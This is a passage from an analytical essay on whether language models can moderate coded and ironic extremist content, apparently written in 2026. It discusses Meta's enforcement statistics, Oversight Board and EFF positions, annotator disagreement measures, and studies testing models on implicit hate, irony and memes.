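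Meta's regular reports don't settle this either. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement in the first half of 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, across all rules combined. It credits language models with a specific gain only on adult nudity, whose prevalence on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in two quarters. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a more flattering figure, saying that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter. But people posted hundreds of billions of items, so a rate just under 0.1% could still mean more than 100 million wrongful removals.

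The comparison with humans also depends on which humans decide what counts as a mistake. Meta uses its most experienced reviewers for this, and heise online reports that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Learning from many reviewers can average out one tired person's errors. But if the reviewers as a group misunderstood a code, the model will probably learn the misunderstanding. Meta also plans to use AI to measure how common violating content is, so a coded post missed by both the moderation system and the measurement system would not appear in the statistics.

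OpenAI makes a more general argument for models that read a written policy, such as its gpt-oss-safeguard. It reports that this method works especially well when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too nuanced for small classifiers, or when there are too few examples to train on. All three conditions apply to a meme that a small group invented last week. OpenAI has since published ready-made policies on teenagers' safety in this format (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026), and someone could write a similar one on extremist memes.

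The test results are harder to interpret. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3% on an internal test, compared with 43.2% for the company's general-purpose GPT-5 model and 52.2% for its internal moderation tool. The scores are low because the model judges each item under several policies at once and gets credit only if every judgment is right. With five policies, a model that got each one right 86% of the time, independently, would score about 47%. The larger model's score therefore doesn't show that it gets half of its individual judgments wrong. The test also doesn't measure how well the model handles irony.

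Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, also sees promise in this method. In a talk reported in Tech Policy Press' *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI*, he recommends giving the model the policy with every decision, so that it only has to read the rules and apply them. In one case, a model's reasoning changed his mind about a post. He still expects errors and biases, and warns against treating the models as a cure-all.

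Some apparent limits have also turned out to be fixable. Language models tend to mistake mentioning a hateful expression, as a reporter does when quoting a slogan, for using it. Bernard describes research in which asking the model to reason step by step substantially reduced these false positives. Optimists can reasonably expect some of today's failures on irony to shrink in the same way.

Even so, Meta says that people will handle "the most nuanced, complex, and high-stakes decisions". Its examples are reports to law enforcement and appeals from users whose accounts it has disabled. Those decisions matter a lot to the people involved, but they aren't necessarily ambiguous, and an ironic meme may not qualify for human review.

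### The post often leaves out what settles its meaning

A model could recognize every code word in use and still be unable to judge the caption "More rocket scientists" under a photo of people queuing outside an asylum office. Suppose 100 accounts post the same photo and caption, 60 out of contempt for migrants and 40 to mock a government forecast. A system that receives only the post has to treat all 100 alike. It makes 40 mistakes if it removes them and 60 if it leaves them up.

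In general, if a share $p$ of identical posts break the rules, then a system that gives them all the same answer has an accuracy on them of at most

$$\max(p,\ 1-p).$$

With $p = 0.6$ the limit is 60%, however good the model is. The model can exceed that limit only with more information, such as the author's other posts, the replies or an explanation from the author. Human reviewers who see only the post face the same limit.

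Within days of Meta's announcement, in late March 2026, the Oversight Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) responded in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They wrote that they knew from experience that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language". They also worried about bias, invented facts, and crises that develop faster than a company can correct its system.

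In the same statement, the co-chairs are quite hopeful about the models. They expect that, if Meta achieves its goals, the models could wrongly remove fewer posts, explain decisions to users better and find violations on a scale human reviewers can't. The models could also improve moderation in languages with little training data and spare reviewers some of the worst material. In return, the co-chairs want regular audits of how the systems actually perform, and they want Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

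On 1 October, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) repeated the list of benefits and risks and announced new research to guide the whole industry. By then the Board had early, confidential access to Meta's new system. The October warning about sarcasm is still no stronger as evidence than the March one, because the passage only summarises what the Board said in March and reports no findings from that access. Most of the Board's six years of experience also comes from older systems. Its warning deserves attention because few outsiders know Meta's moderation as well, but it doesn't measure how often the new models misread jokes.

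EFF puts more weight on the kind of judgment involved. Writing on its behalf in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) argue that wrongful removals are "a predictable consequence" of asking automated systems to judge language, culture, context and identity at scale. One of their examples is how rules against extremist content affect people who document human rights abuses. The same video of an execution can be propaganda when a militant posts it and evidence when an investigator does.

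Some of EFF's evidence is about systems that platforms no longer rely on in the same way. It cites documents, leaked from Meta by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, according to which software for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. EFF doesn't explain what the 77% is a share of, and we can't infer from it how a language model from 2026 would read those posts. The figure better supports the narrower claim that a system can fail badly in one language while the company keeps using it. EFF accepts that training could make AI models more precise, but says "the jury is still out" on whether it will.

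Because EFF emphasizes context, it wants automated systems to flag and prioritize posts, while people interpret the context and handle sensitive cases. It also wants users to be able to appeal and explain what they meant, and a human to decide the appeal promptly. EFF endorses the Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards under which companies should automate removals only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process.

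Organisations that want platforms to remove more content also ask for more context. CyberWell (2026), which monitors antisemitism online, told the Oversight Board in October that interpreting context remains a challenge for moderation. It also complained that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against large accounts that repeatedly spread hateful content. EFF worries more about platforms removing posts they should have left up. Both concerns make sense if a post's meaning depends on context outside it, because a system without that context will wrongly remove some posts and wrongly keep others.

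Supporters of the models reasonably reply that platforms can give the model the context. The platform already has the author's biography, earlier posts and replies, and a model can read hundreds of posts in the time a reviewer takes to read a few. Some systems already include this information in the prompt. In the example of the 100 identical posts, a model that saw each account's history might separate most of the 60 hostile authors from the 40 others.

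The disagreement is then about how often the extra material would be enough. It should be enough when the author praises Hitler in other posts. It would help less with a new account or with someone who is sarcastic about everything. Extremists who want to be able to deny what they meant can also keep their profiles as ambiguous as their memes.

### Some posts have no single correct label

Reviewers can disagree even when they have plenty of context, as members of the Oversight Board did over the "Slavic Army" post. They might have agreed with more information about its author, but they disagreed partly about what the symbol meant and how much its other meanings should count.

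In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), the language technology researcher Barbara Plank argues that annotators sometimes make careless mistakes, but also disagree because a task is subjective or more than one answer is plausible. She calls the differences that remain when annotators are careful "human label variation". Teams that build training data often ask several annotators to label each item, then treat their differences as noise and keep only the majority's answer. Plank objects that this assumes each item has a single correct label.

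Suppose five careful annotators read a meme, and three think it glorifies a banned movement while two think it mocks one. A majority vote records the meme as a violation. A model that labels it satire gets no credit, even though two of the five annotators agree. A model that labels it a violation with complete certainty gets full marks. Researchers can instead keep all five labels and reward a model for predicting the split. The best answer would be about a 60% probability of a violation, and the platform could see from it that people disagree about the meme.

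However, platforms don't always want to preserve the variation. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) distinguishes two aims for collecting labels. A team that wants to learn what different people believe should encourage annotators to use their own judgment, while a team that wants a model to apply one view consistently should give them detailed instructions and discourage personal judgment. A platform enforcing its own rules usually wants consistency, which it can increase by writing rules that leave less to interpret.

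For instance, a platform could ban every Kolovrat, whatever the author meant by it. Reviewers would then agree much more often, because they would only have to recognise the symbol. But the platform would also remove posts by neo-pagans who use it religiously. The rule would create a correct answer by treating neo-pagan and neo-Nazi uses of the symbol alike, and clearer wording can't show whether that is a good decision.

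Keydar and colleagues review legal scholarship on the choice between specific rules and flexible standards. Specific rules let people know in advance what they may do, and observers can more easily check whether a platform has applied them correctly. They also let people "walk the line", which suits extremists who study the rules to find out what they can get away with. A flexible standard can cover new tricks, but it is less predictable and gives more power to those who enforce it. It may also deter people from conduct it doesn't forbid. Keydar and colleagues stress that the choice is political because each option favours some people over others.

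They also argue that language models complicate the choice. A model in effect applies what they call "rules by the millions", tiny rules that no policy team wrote, each suited to a particular context. One might allow a rune on a book cover and another might forbid it beside a rifle. This could make decisions very sensitive to context, but it also means that the model settles many disputed cases in ways nobody chose.

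*Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) takes this line of thought furthest, arguing that researchers have concentrated too much on accuracy. It argues that the better accuracy of language models hardly justifies their extra cost and delay in easy cases, and that accuracy matters less as a goal in hard ones. It recommends that platforms instead use the models to make moderation decisions more legitimate, for example by giving human reviewers more context and letting users take part in those decisions. The argument about cost is the weaker one, since Meta was already using language models for about half of its reviews by mid-2026, but the argument about hard cases doesn't depend on what the models cost.

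If legitimacy is the aim, users' opinions about who should judge them matter too. Bernard reports that Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School has described an "LLM trust deficit" in studies of how people react to AI moderation. People might therefore object to a model's decision even if a human reviewer would have made the same one. Such objections would be a poor measure of the model's accuracy, but a platform that wants users to accept its decisions can't ignore them.

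Even measurements that look objective can depend on who does the labelling. On Instagram, the estimated prevalence of adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. Nudity is far easier to judge than irony, so similar changes could affect the figures for ironic posts even more.

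Annotators can disagree even when there is a right answer. If two of the five don't know that 88 stands for "Heil Hitler", they have missed the meaning of a post that uses it, and someone can explain it to them. A platform must also do something with every post, even if it only adds a warning or shows the post to fewer people. An estimate that 60% of readers would object may be the most honest answer, but someone still has to decide whether 60% is enough to justify action.

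### Where the answers lead to different predictions

The three answers lead to different expectations on five points, and researchers can gather evidence on each.

| Disputed point | Models match reviewers | The post lacks context | No single right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a right label exist? | Usually, and experienced reviewers can supply it | Usually, but it may depend on facts outside the post | Not for some posts, unless a rule creates one |
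| How well do models read text and memes? | At least as well as reviewers, and better with each new model | Well when the post is enough, badly when identical posts differ in meaning | Well where people agree; where they don't, the score depends on whose labels count |
| Do good results last? | Yes, because models adapt to new codes and platforms can update prompts | Only while the system receives current context | Only until new codes require new decisions about the rules |
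| What do errors cost? | Less than before, because there are fewer of both kinds | Most for people whose meaning depends on context, such as satirists and journalists | It depends on whose reading counts, so someone has to justify the choice |
| Can a system recognise hard cases? | Well enough to leave the most nuanced decisions to people | Often not, because a coded post can look ordinary | Partly, by predicting disagreement, but a reviewer may not resolve it |

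Researchers count a model's errors against labels that someone assigned, so whether a right label exists affects all the other measurements. Disagreement among annotators doesn't by itself show whether one exists. If they agree once they learn what a code means or see the author's profile, they were only missing information, as EFF's argument would suggest. If they still disagree with that information, Plank's explanation fits better.

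Researchers can test how well a model interprets posts by giving it the same posts with and without context. If it matches well-informed reviewers when given only the post, Meta's case becomes much stronger. A large improvement with context would support the Oversight Board's and EFF's concerns, but it would also show that platforms could improve their systems by supplying that context. Memes need separate tests because a model might understand a caption and still miss how the picture changes its meaning.

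Test results can go out of date when either the posts or the model changes. The Decoder reports that Meta was using Google's Gemini for moderation before it told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta's comparison with human reviewers doesn't identify the model that produced the percentages. A newer model may well do better, but a platform would need to test it again on new codes to find out.

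The people involved disagree less about how much harm moderation errors do in total than about who is harmed. A system that makes fewer mistakes and finds more violations is better on both counts if the gains extend to the posts and groups that critics worry about. If most of the improvement comes from posts involving nudity and scams, satirists could have more posts removed and targets of coded abuse could see more of it, even while the average improves. Researchers therefore need separate error rates for different kinds of posts and users.

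Recognising hard cases matters for every proposal to keep people involved. Meta can leave nuanced decisions to people only if its systems pick those posts out of billions, and EFF's reviewers can interpret context only for posts that reach them. The Oversight Board has asked for advice on how platforms should route posts to human review. Uncertainty scores may help with a meme that the model classifies with low confidence. They will help much less with a code that was missing from its training data, because the model may classify the post as harmless with high confidence. A reviewer is then unlikely to see the post unless a user complains.

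## Whether an ambiguous post has one right label

Researchers need posts with labels they trust to count a model's mistakes, but the people who label coded and ironic posts often disagree. In *Latent Hatred* (2021), a collection of tweets for studying implicit hate, three crowd workers labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hateful. At least two agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%. A two-to-one vote therefore decided the label for about half of the tweets, and a model that gives the outvoted worker's label is marked wrong.

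If the outvoted worker understood the tweet and simply judged it differently, it is less clear that the model made a mistake.

### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure is the share of posts on which two annotators give the same label. It is too flattering when violations are rare. Two annotators who each flag 10% of posts at random, without reading them, will agree on 82%. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

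$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, given how often the annotators use each label. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

The two random annotators would disagree on 18% of posts. If annotators who read the posts disagree on 9%, alpha is $1 - 9/18 = 0.5$, even though they agree on 91%. If they each flagged half of the posts, they would disagree on 50% by chance, and the same 9% would give an alpha of 0.82. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa, which some of the studies below use, make a similar correction. Krippendorff suggested 0.667 as a threshold for reliable labels, and values in hate speech research are often lower.

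A low agreement score partly reflects which posts the researchers chose. For *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022), annotators collected only passages of extreme speech, and other annotators then judged how extreme each one was. The researchers attribute the low agreement partly to the absence of neutral passages, which are easier to recognise. A platform's ordinary traffic contains many easy posts, so overall agreement may be high even if reviewers can't agree about ironic memes.

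### How disagreement limits accuracy

Suppose 60% of readers think a meme praises a banned movement and 40% think it mocks the movement. The best single answer, that it is a violation, will match a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time. If half of the posts in a test are like this one and readers are unanimous about the rest, the best possible agreement with a random reader is

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.8.$$

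No system could score higher than 80% on this test. Unlike the earlier limit for identical posts by different authors, this limit can remain even when readers know everything about the author.

The same calculation for *Latent Hatred* gives a similar figure. A system that always chose the most common label would match a randomly chosen one of the three workers about 80% of the time. Some of those disagreements wouldn't matter to a platform that removes both explicit and implicit hate.

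Most tests hide this limit because they compare the model with the majority's label, which makes a score of 100% look possible. But the majority on a small panel depends partly on who happened to be chosen. If 60% of all readers see a violation, a majority of three randomly chosen readers will agree only about 65% of the time ($0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 \approx 0.65$). A model that always gave the answer most readers would give would be marked wrong on about 35% of such posts.

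Some researchers who study irony now publish every reader's label. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) uses one such collection, the English Perspectivist Irony Corpus, which has 3,000 pairs of posts and replies from Twitter and Reddit and 14,172 labels, typically five per pair. A larger collection, MultiPICo, has 18,778 exchanges in nine languages, with 94,342 labels from 506 people. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement that used MultiPICo and another 7,036 items that readers had rated for sarcasm on a six-point scale.

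Many of these collections also record who the readers were. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, lists age, gender and nationality for the English irony corpus, and those three plus ethnicity and employment status for MultiPICo. Researchers can use these details to study whether particular groups interpret irony differently. But the exchanges are general social media conversation, so they can't show how readers would interpret a joke that an extremist wrote to make them disagree.

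### Models struggle with the texts that divide people

If human disagreement limits accuracy, models should agree least with people on the texts that people dispute. Nakamura, Tan and Yean tested this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), using texts from 14 political science studies. From each study they took 100 random texts and one yes-or-no question, such as whether a speech presents climate change as a security issue. Thirteen language models answered the questions, the oldest released in May 2024 and the newest, GPT-5.5, in April 2026. The three researchers, all PhD students trained in political science, also answered them, following the same written instructions as the models and without discussing difficult cases.

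The three human coders agreed well on some questions and hardly at all on others. Their alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, which is slightly worse than chance. The researchers divided the studies into two groups of seven:

| | Average alpha among the human coders | Alpha between models and coders |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
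| Studies with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The ranges leave out the oldest model, Mistral 7B, which did worse. The other twelve models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other.

To examine individual texts, the researchers set aside one coder at a time. They called a text clear if the other two coders agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, and compared each model with the one set aside. In the studies with higher human agreement, the models matched that coder on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other studies, the figures were 81% and 65%. The models also disagreed with each other more on texts that divided the coders, so a platform could use disagreement between models to choose posts for human review.

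Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model's disagreement with a human coder doesn't prove that the model is wrong. This seems right for disputed texts, but similar rates of agreement don't show that either the coders or the models are reading correctly. If they all missed a coded meaning, they would agree and all be wrong. The coders also had no training or practice on these tasks. As the researchers acknowledge, a trained team would probably have agreed more often, which would have set a higher standard for the models.

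Part of the disagreement came from vague instructions. The researchers rewrote the instructions for one question, which separated political from military content, adding clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the coders, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two of the smaller, older models did worse, perhaps because the new instructions were longer.

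A platform could improve agreement in the same way, but a consistent rule, such as the ban on every Kolovrat, can still be crude. Nakamura and colleagues point out that counting a keyword is perfectly repeatable but usually measures the underlying concept badly.

The researchers also recruited 165 people online, each of whom labelled 20 texts from one of the studies. These crowd workers agreed with the three coders much less than the recent models did. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), an earlier comparison, found instead that crowd workers were closer to experts than ChatGPT was. The two studies used different tasks and models, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the newer result suggests that crowd labels may be less reliable than the recent models they are used to grade.

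The texts in Nakamura and colleagues' study included speeches at the United Nations and medieval advice to rulers, but no extremist memes. Most of the questions asked about topics or styles of argument, and whether a passage is about taxes, for example, rarely depends on whether its author is joking. The study is good evidence that models have trouble with the texts that divide people, but it can't show how often people disagree about extremist irony. They probably disagree about it more often than they did about the study's texts, since some of the people who post it want readers to disagree.

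### The same words and different labels

People can also disagree after noticing the same thing. In the hate speech dataset HateXplain, three crowd workers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) reanalysed these labels in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* and found that workers disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. Of the 950 posts they disagreed on in the test set, 405 (43%) divided them only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. For the rest, at least one worker labelled the post normal.

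Many workers who chose different labels for the same post seem to have focused on the same words but disagreed about what counts as hate. The researchers compared pairs of workers on the 405 posts, dividing the number of words that both had highlighted by the number that either had. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58% had an overlap of at least half, and some had highlighted identical words. Their average overlap was 0.586, compared with 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the workers had simply misread the posts, those who chose different labels would probably have highlighted different words.

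Misreading could still explain some of the disagreements, especially with coded posts. Two workers might both highlight "rocket scientists" in the German joke about migrants, even if only one knows the far-right use of the phrase. The researchers also say they can't fully separate different thresholds from carelessness with only three workers per post.

Muhumuza and colleagues then trained classifiers based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. The classifiers were about 80% accurate on posts that the workers agreed about and 58% accurate on the others. Training a classifier on the proportion of votes for each label, instead of the majority's choice, made almost no difference. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because a classifier can't reliably predict which way a close vote among three strangers went. The 58% figure is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable than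 BERT.

An ordinary political joke with no coded meaning can also divide readers. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) discuss a tweet saying that Donald Trump must love April Fools' Day, the one day of the year when fake news is acceptable. Three of its six raters called it offensive. They suggest that some raters saw mockery of a politician as disrespect, while others saw legitimate humour.

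Another of their examples is a tweet that criticises men for calling their girlfriends insulting names and repeats those names. Two of the five raters called it offensive. Meta's exception for condemning hateful speech would settle this case, but the raters had no such rule.

Video seems to cause similar difficulties. For *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) had people answer five questions about each of 300 TikTok videos on the 2024 state election in Saxony, Germany, all of which the platform had removed. People agreed well about whether a video was political (alpha 0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony (0.74), but less well about whether it was intolerant (0.48) or entertaining. The researchers therefore divided the questions into high and low agreement, using Krippendorff's threshold of 0.667, and tested models on each group separately. They used two families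 of open vision-language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL.

The best models in both families had an F1 score of 0.95 against the majority's answers on whether a video was political. For the disputed questions, the researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the model's estimated probability of a yes and the share of people who answered yes. If three of five people call a video intolerant, an estimate of 60% scores a perfect 0, while an estimate of 100% scores $(1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16$.

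Larger models did no better at predicting disagreement about intolerance. Gemma scored 0.17 with 12 billion parameters and 0.31 with 27 billion, while Qwen scored 0.12 with 7 billion and 0.20 with 72 billion (lower is better). Answering "50%" for every video would score 0.25 at worst, so the largest Gemma did worse than that fixed answer would have. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them overconfident when people are unsure.

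The small Qwen's good score doesn't show that it understood intolerance best, since it was the worst of the six models at recognising political videos. The researchers also divided their material by question, not by video, so "intolerant" may be a harder question than "political" for reasons other than people's disagreement about it. But a platform that tested these models only on questions people agree about would have been too optimistic about how well they judge intolerance, the question that matters most for moderation.

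### Whose reading a model reproduces

When people disagree, a model's answer will match some of them better than others. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) looked for national patterns in such disagreement using 300 memes, each in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin versions. At least five native speakers judged each version, from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China respectively, and the majority decided their country's label.

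Each pair of countries gave the same label to 74% of the memes on average. The United States and Germany agreed most often, at 78%, and the United States and India least often, at 67%. All five countries agreed on only 44%. They differed most over memes about transgender people, where pairs agreed on 61% on average and the United States and China agreed on 42%.

Nationality explains only some of this disagreement. When the researchers randomly grouped annotators from all five countries, the groups agreed with each other 79% of the time, only five percentage points more than the average pair of countries. Annotators from the same country also disagreed often, with alpha between 0.39 and 0.47 within each country.

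Sometimes annotators in one country read a meme differently because they knew something the others probably didn't. Only the German annotators considered a meme with the caption "just in time for new year in cologne" hateful. On New Year's Eve 2015, people in Cologne reported hundreds of sexual offences, which set off a fierce argument about Germany's refugee policy. Someone who didn't know this would read the caption as a remark about a holiday.

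Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both the United States and India to explain memes on which annotators from the two countries disagreed. About 54% of their explanations concerned social norms or sensitivity about minorities. Another 31% concerned historical and political context, or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Telling annotators the missing background might resolve many disagreements of the second kind, but probably few of the first. These proportions are rough because they come from few people and memes.

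The researchers then tested five vision-language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In 42 of 50 combinations of model, meme language and input, the model's answers were closest to the American labels. When GPT-4o saw the English memes, it matched about 76% of the American labels and 63% of the Indian ones. Writing the prompt in another country's language made little difference to how well the answers matched that country's labels, and naming the country generally made the match slightly worse. Newer models may lean less towards American judgements, but a company would need to test them against each country's labels to know. The researchers also removed captions with wordplay to make translation easier, so the memes leave out one common way of hiding a meaning.

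A prompt can also push a model towards one side of politics. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) gave six open models short descriptions of invented characters and had them fill in a political questionnaire as each one. For each model, they chose 400 characters with extreme views and had the model judge posts as each character. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The text model Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, scored 80.8% with no character and 81.3% on average with one.

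The characters still judged differently. As left-wing libertarians, the largest text model, Llama 3.1-70B, called 36.7% of posts hateful, compared with 31.5% as right-wing authoritarians. The difference was bigger on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which the original annotators had labelled hateful:

| Share that Llama 3.1-70B called hateful | As left-wing characters | As right-wing characters |
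|---|---|---|
| Attacks on left-wingers | 61% | 41% |
| Attacks on right-wingers | 63% | 76% |

Each side caught more of the attacks on its own group than the other side did. In a smaller Llama model, the left-wing characters instead flagged more attacks on every group than the right-wing characters did.

Civelli and colleagues show how a prompt can affect moderation, but not how ordinary prompts usually do, since no sensible platform would tell its system to think like a political extremist. More worrying for platforms, accuracy barely changed, because the characters' extra correct decisions on some posts roughly offset their extra mistakes on others. A company that monitored only average accuracy could miss a political slant.

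### What experts can settle

Experts on extremist movements know codes that most people don't, so they should be able to settle some disputes among crowd workers. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reviews earlier findings that experts agree with each other more than crowd workers do. Untrained workers tend to look for offensive keywords, so they may call more posts hateful than experts would.

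The best evidence for using expert annotators comes from research on antisemitism. *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content* (2019) describes a tweet by MEMRI, an organisation that tracks antisemitism in Middle Eastern media. One annotator, who was less familiar with such organisations, labelled the tweet antisemitic, while another recognised that it was calling out antisemitism. Two other annotators disagreed about a different tweet, apparently because only one had read the article it linked to. Both disputes had a right answer, and the annotators needed only more knowledge or time to find it.

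Jikeli, Karali and colleagues (2023), in *Antisemitic Messages?*, built a dataset around this idea. Eight annotators, who had all studied or researched antisemitism, labelled tweets in pairs and could look at threads, images and links when a tweet was unclear. They applied the definition of antisemitism adopted by the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) and had to name which part of it a tweet met. Their agreement was 0.66 (Cohen's kappa) before they discussed their answers, and afterwards they agreed on almost everything. They attributed their initial disagreements to tiredness, missing context and overlooked details.

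This is strong evidence that experts can resolve many disagreements, but the final agreement is overstated because the researchers left out the tweets that the pairs couldn't settle. The annotators also agreed only on whether the tweets met the definition, not on whether the definition was right. The researchers sensibly kept these questions separate by including a box on the form where annotators could say they personally disagreed with the result. Platform reviewers are in much the same position when they apply a rule they dislike.

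*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) covers hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. An expert labelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd workers' answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 96% of the comments where the workers were unanimous, but on only 72% of those where they were split. So for more than a quarter of the split comments, the "correct" label depended on whether the researchers trusted the expert or the majority. The researchers used only one expert, so they couldn't test whether a second would have agreed with the first.

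Their workers also found it harder to judge a comment's attitude, which irony disguises, than to recognise its subject. In an early trial, a single question about hostility produced a Fleiss' kappa of just 0.18. The researchers then asked first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. Alpha was 0.57 to 0.59 for the first question but 0.43 to 0.49 for the second.

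When annotators disagree about a post, researchers often let an expert choose the label. For *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (2020), trained annotators disagreed about 4,478 tweets, or 22% of the total, and one of two experts then chose the label for each. In 347 cases the expert picked a label that neither annotator had given, most often "criticism" where one annotator had seen hostility and the other had seen nothing relevant. The experts may well have been right, but the fact that an expert settled a dispute doesn't show that the label was correct.

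Experts who label the same difficult material separately often disagree too. Nakamura and colleagues recruited five specialists in two of their topics to label texts on which the models had agreed most or least. Specialists in the same topic gave the same answer 93% of the time on the texts with the most model agreement, but only 60% of the time on those with the least, the same rate as the three PhD students.

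Three legal experts had similar trouble in *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), where they judged whether hostile tweets about immigrants and women could lead to prosecution in Italy or the United Kingdom. Even the two who agreed most had agreement scores of only 0.59 for Italy and 0.61 for the UK. One expert judged a tweet prosecutable after considering its timing, the political climate and an implied reference to the wall on the US–Mexico border. The experts disagreed about how much that context should count, so knowing the law wasn't enough to settle the question.

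*Beyond Dataset Creation* (Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2024) studied material closer to ironic extremism, namely jihadist and far-right posts from social media, messaging channels and forums. A specialist contractor first labelled the posts under fixed guidelines. Two trained linguists, encouraged to use their own judgement, then relabelled the French posts and many of the English ones. Agreement on how strongly a post called for action, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.43 in French and only 0.13 in English.

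These figures exaggerate the difficulty somewhat, because the researchers wanted to capture different views, the linguists were native speakers of French, not English, and kappa treats a small difference on the five-level scale as a complete disagreement. But the choice of labels did affect a model's score. Riabi and colleagues took a model trained on the contractor's French labels and tested it on a separate set of posts. Its F1 score was 66% against the contractor's labels for those posts and 53% against the majority label from all three annotators.

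Experts can also disagree about how to define antisemitism. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) describes the dispute between supporters of the IHRA definition and supporters of the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism. The Declaration puts more emphasis on context and borderline cases, and identifies criticisms of Israel that are not antisemitic in themselves. The researchers consider it hard to apply automatically, because many of its distinctions depend on context and intentions that the text usually doesn't reveal. Two experts who recognise every antisemitic code could still label a harsh post about Israel differently if they used different definitions. A platform can end that dispute by adopting one definition, but knowledge of the codes doesn't determine which one it should adopt.

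## How well language models read coded and ironic text

A platform with a definition still needs a way to apply it to coded posts. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, give the example of "soy". The word usually refers to a bean, but some people use it to call a man liberal, weak and effeminate, as in "That guy has soy face". To moderate such a comment, a model has to recognize the second meaning and judge whether the author intends it. If so, it has to work out whether the author is insulting someone, quoting an insult or making fun of people who talk like this. It then has to apply the platform's rule, which may cover insults against ethnic groups but not against liberals.

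If a model handles each of these four steps correctly 90% of the time, independently, it will get all four right on about 66% of posts ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$). Its verdicts may be right more often, because a model can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. When Mendelsohn and colleagues gave GPT-4 a message containing "did you see Kyle?", which sounds like "Sieg Heil", it detected white supremacy but missed the pun and gave a false explanation. A test that scores only verdicts would count this as a success, though the model might well miss the same pun in a message with fewer other clues.

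### Tests of models that have since been replaced

*Latent Hatred* contains 21,480 tweets from the accounts of known hate groups, with labels that were often decided by a two-to-one vote. It sorts the implicitly hateful ones into types such as incitement, stereotyping, white grievance and irony. Irony accounts for 797 of the implicitly hateful tweets, about one in eight.

In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model, on these tweets. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, which counts rare and common categories equally. Gemini scored 0.70 at detecting whether a tweet was hateful, but 0.26 at identifying the type of implicit hate. A simple classifier that the researchers trained on part of the collection scored 0.72 and 0.51 on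 the same two tasks.

The score of 0.26 probably understates how well Gemini read the tweets. Each tweet is labelled with only one type, even when several fit. For example, a tweet telling "aryan men & women" to rise up or see the white race disappear is labelled white grievance, although Brook and Markov think incitement fits better. The classifier could learn such labelling habits from its training examples, but Gemini had only the names of the types. Both scores are averages over all the types, so they don't measure how well either model recognised irony.

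Mendelsohn and colleagues tested whether a version of GPT-3 knew the coded meanings in their glossary of dog whistles. They put 480 terms and variants into 12 differently worded prompts each, and one of them read all 5,760 answers. The wording mattered a great deal:

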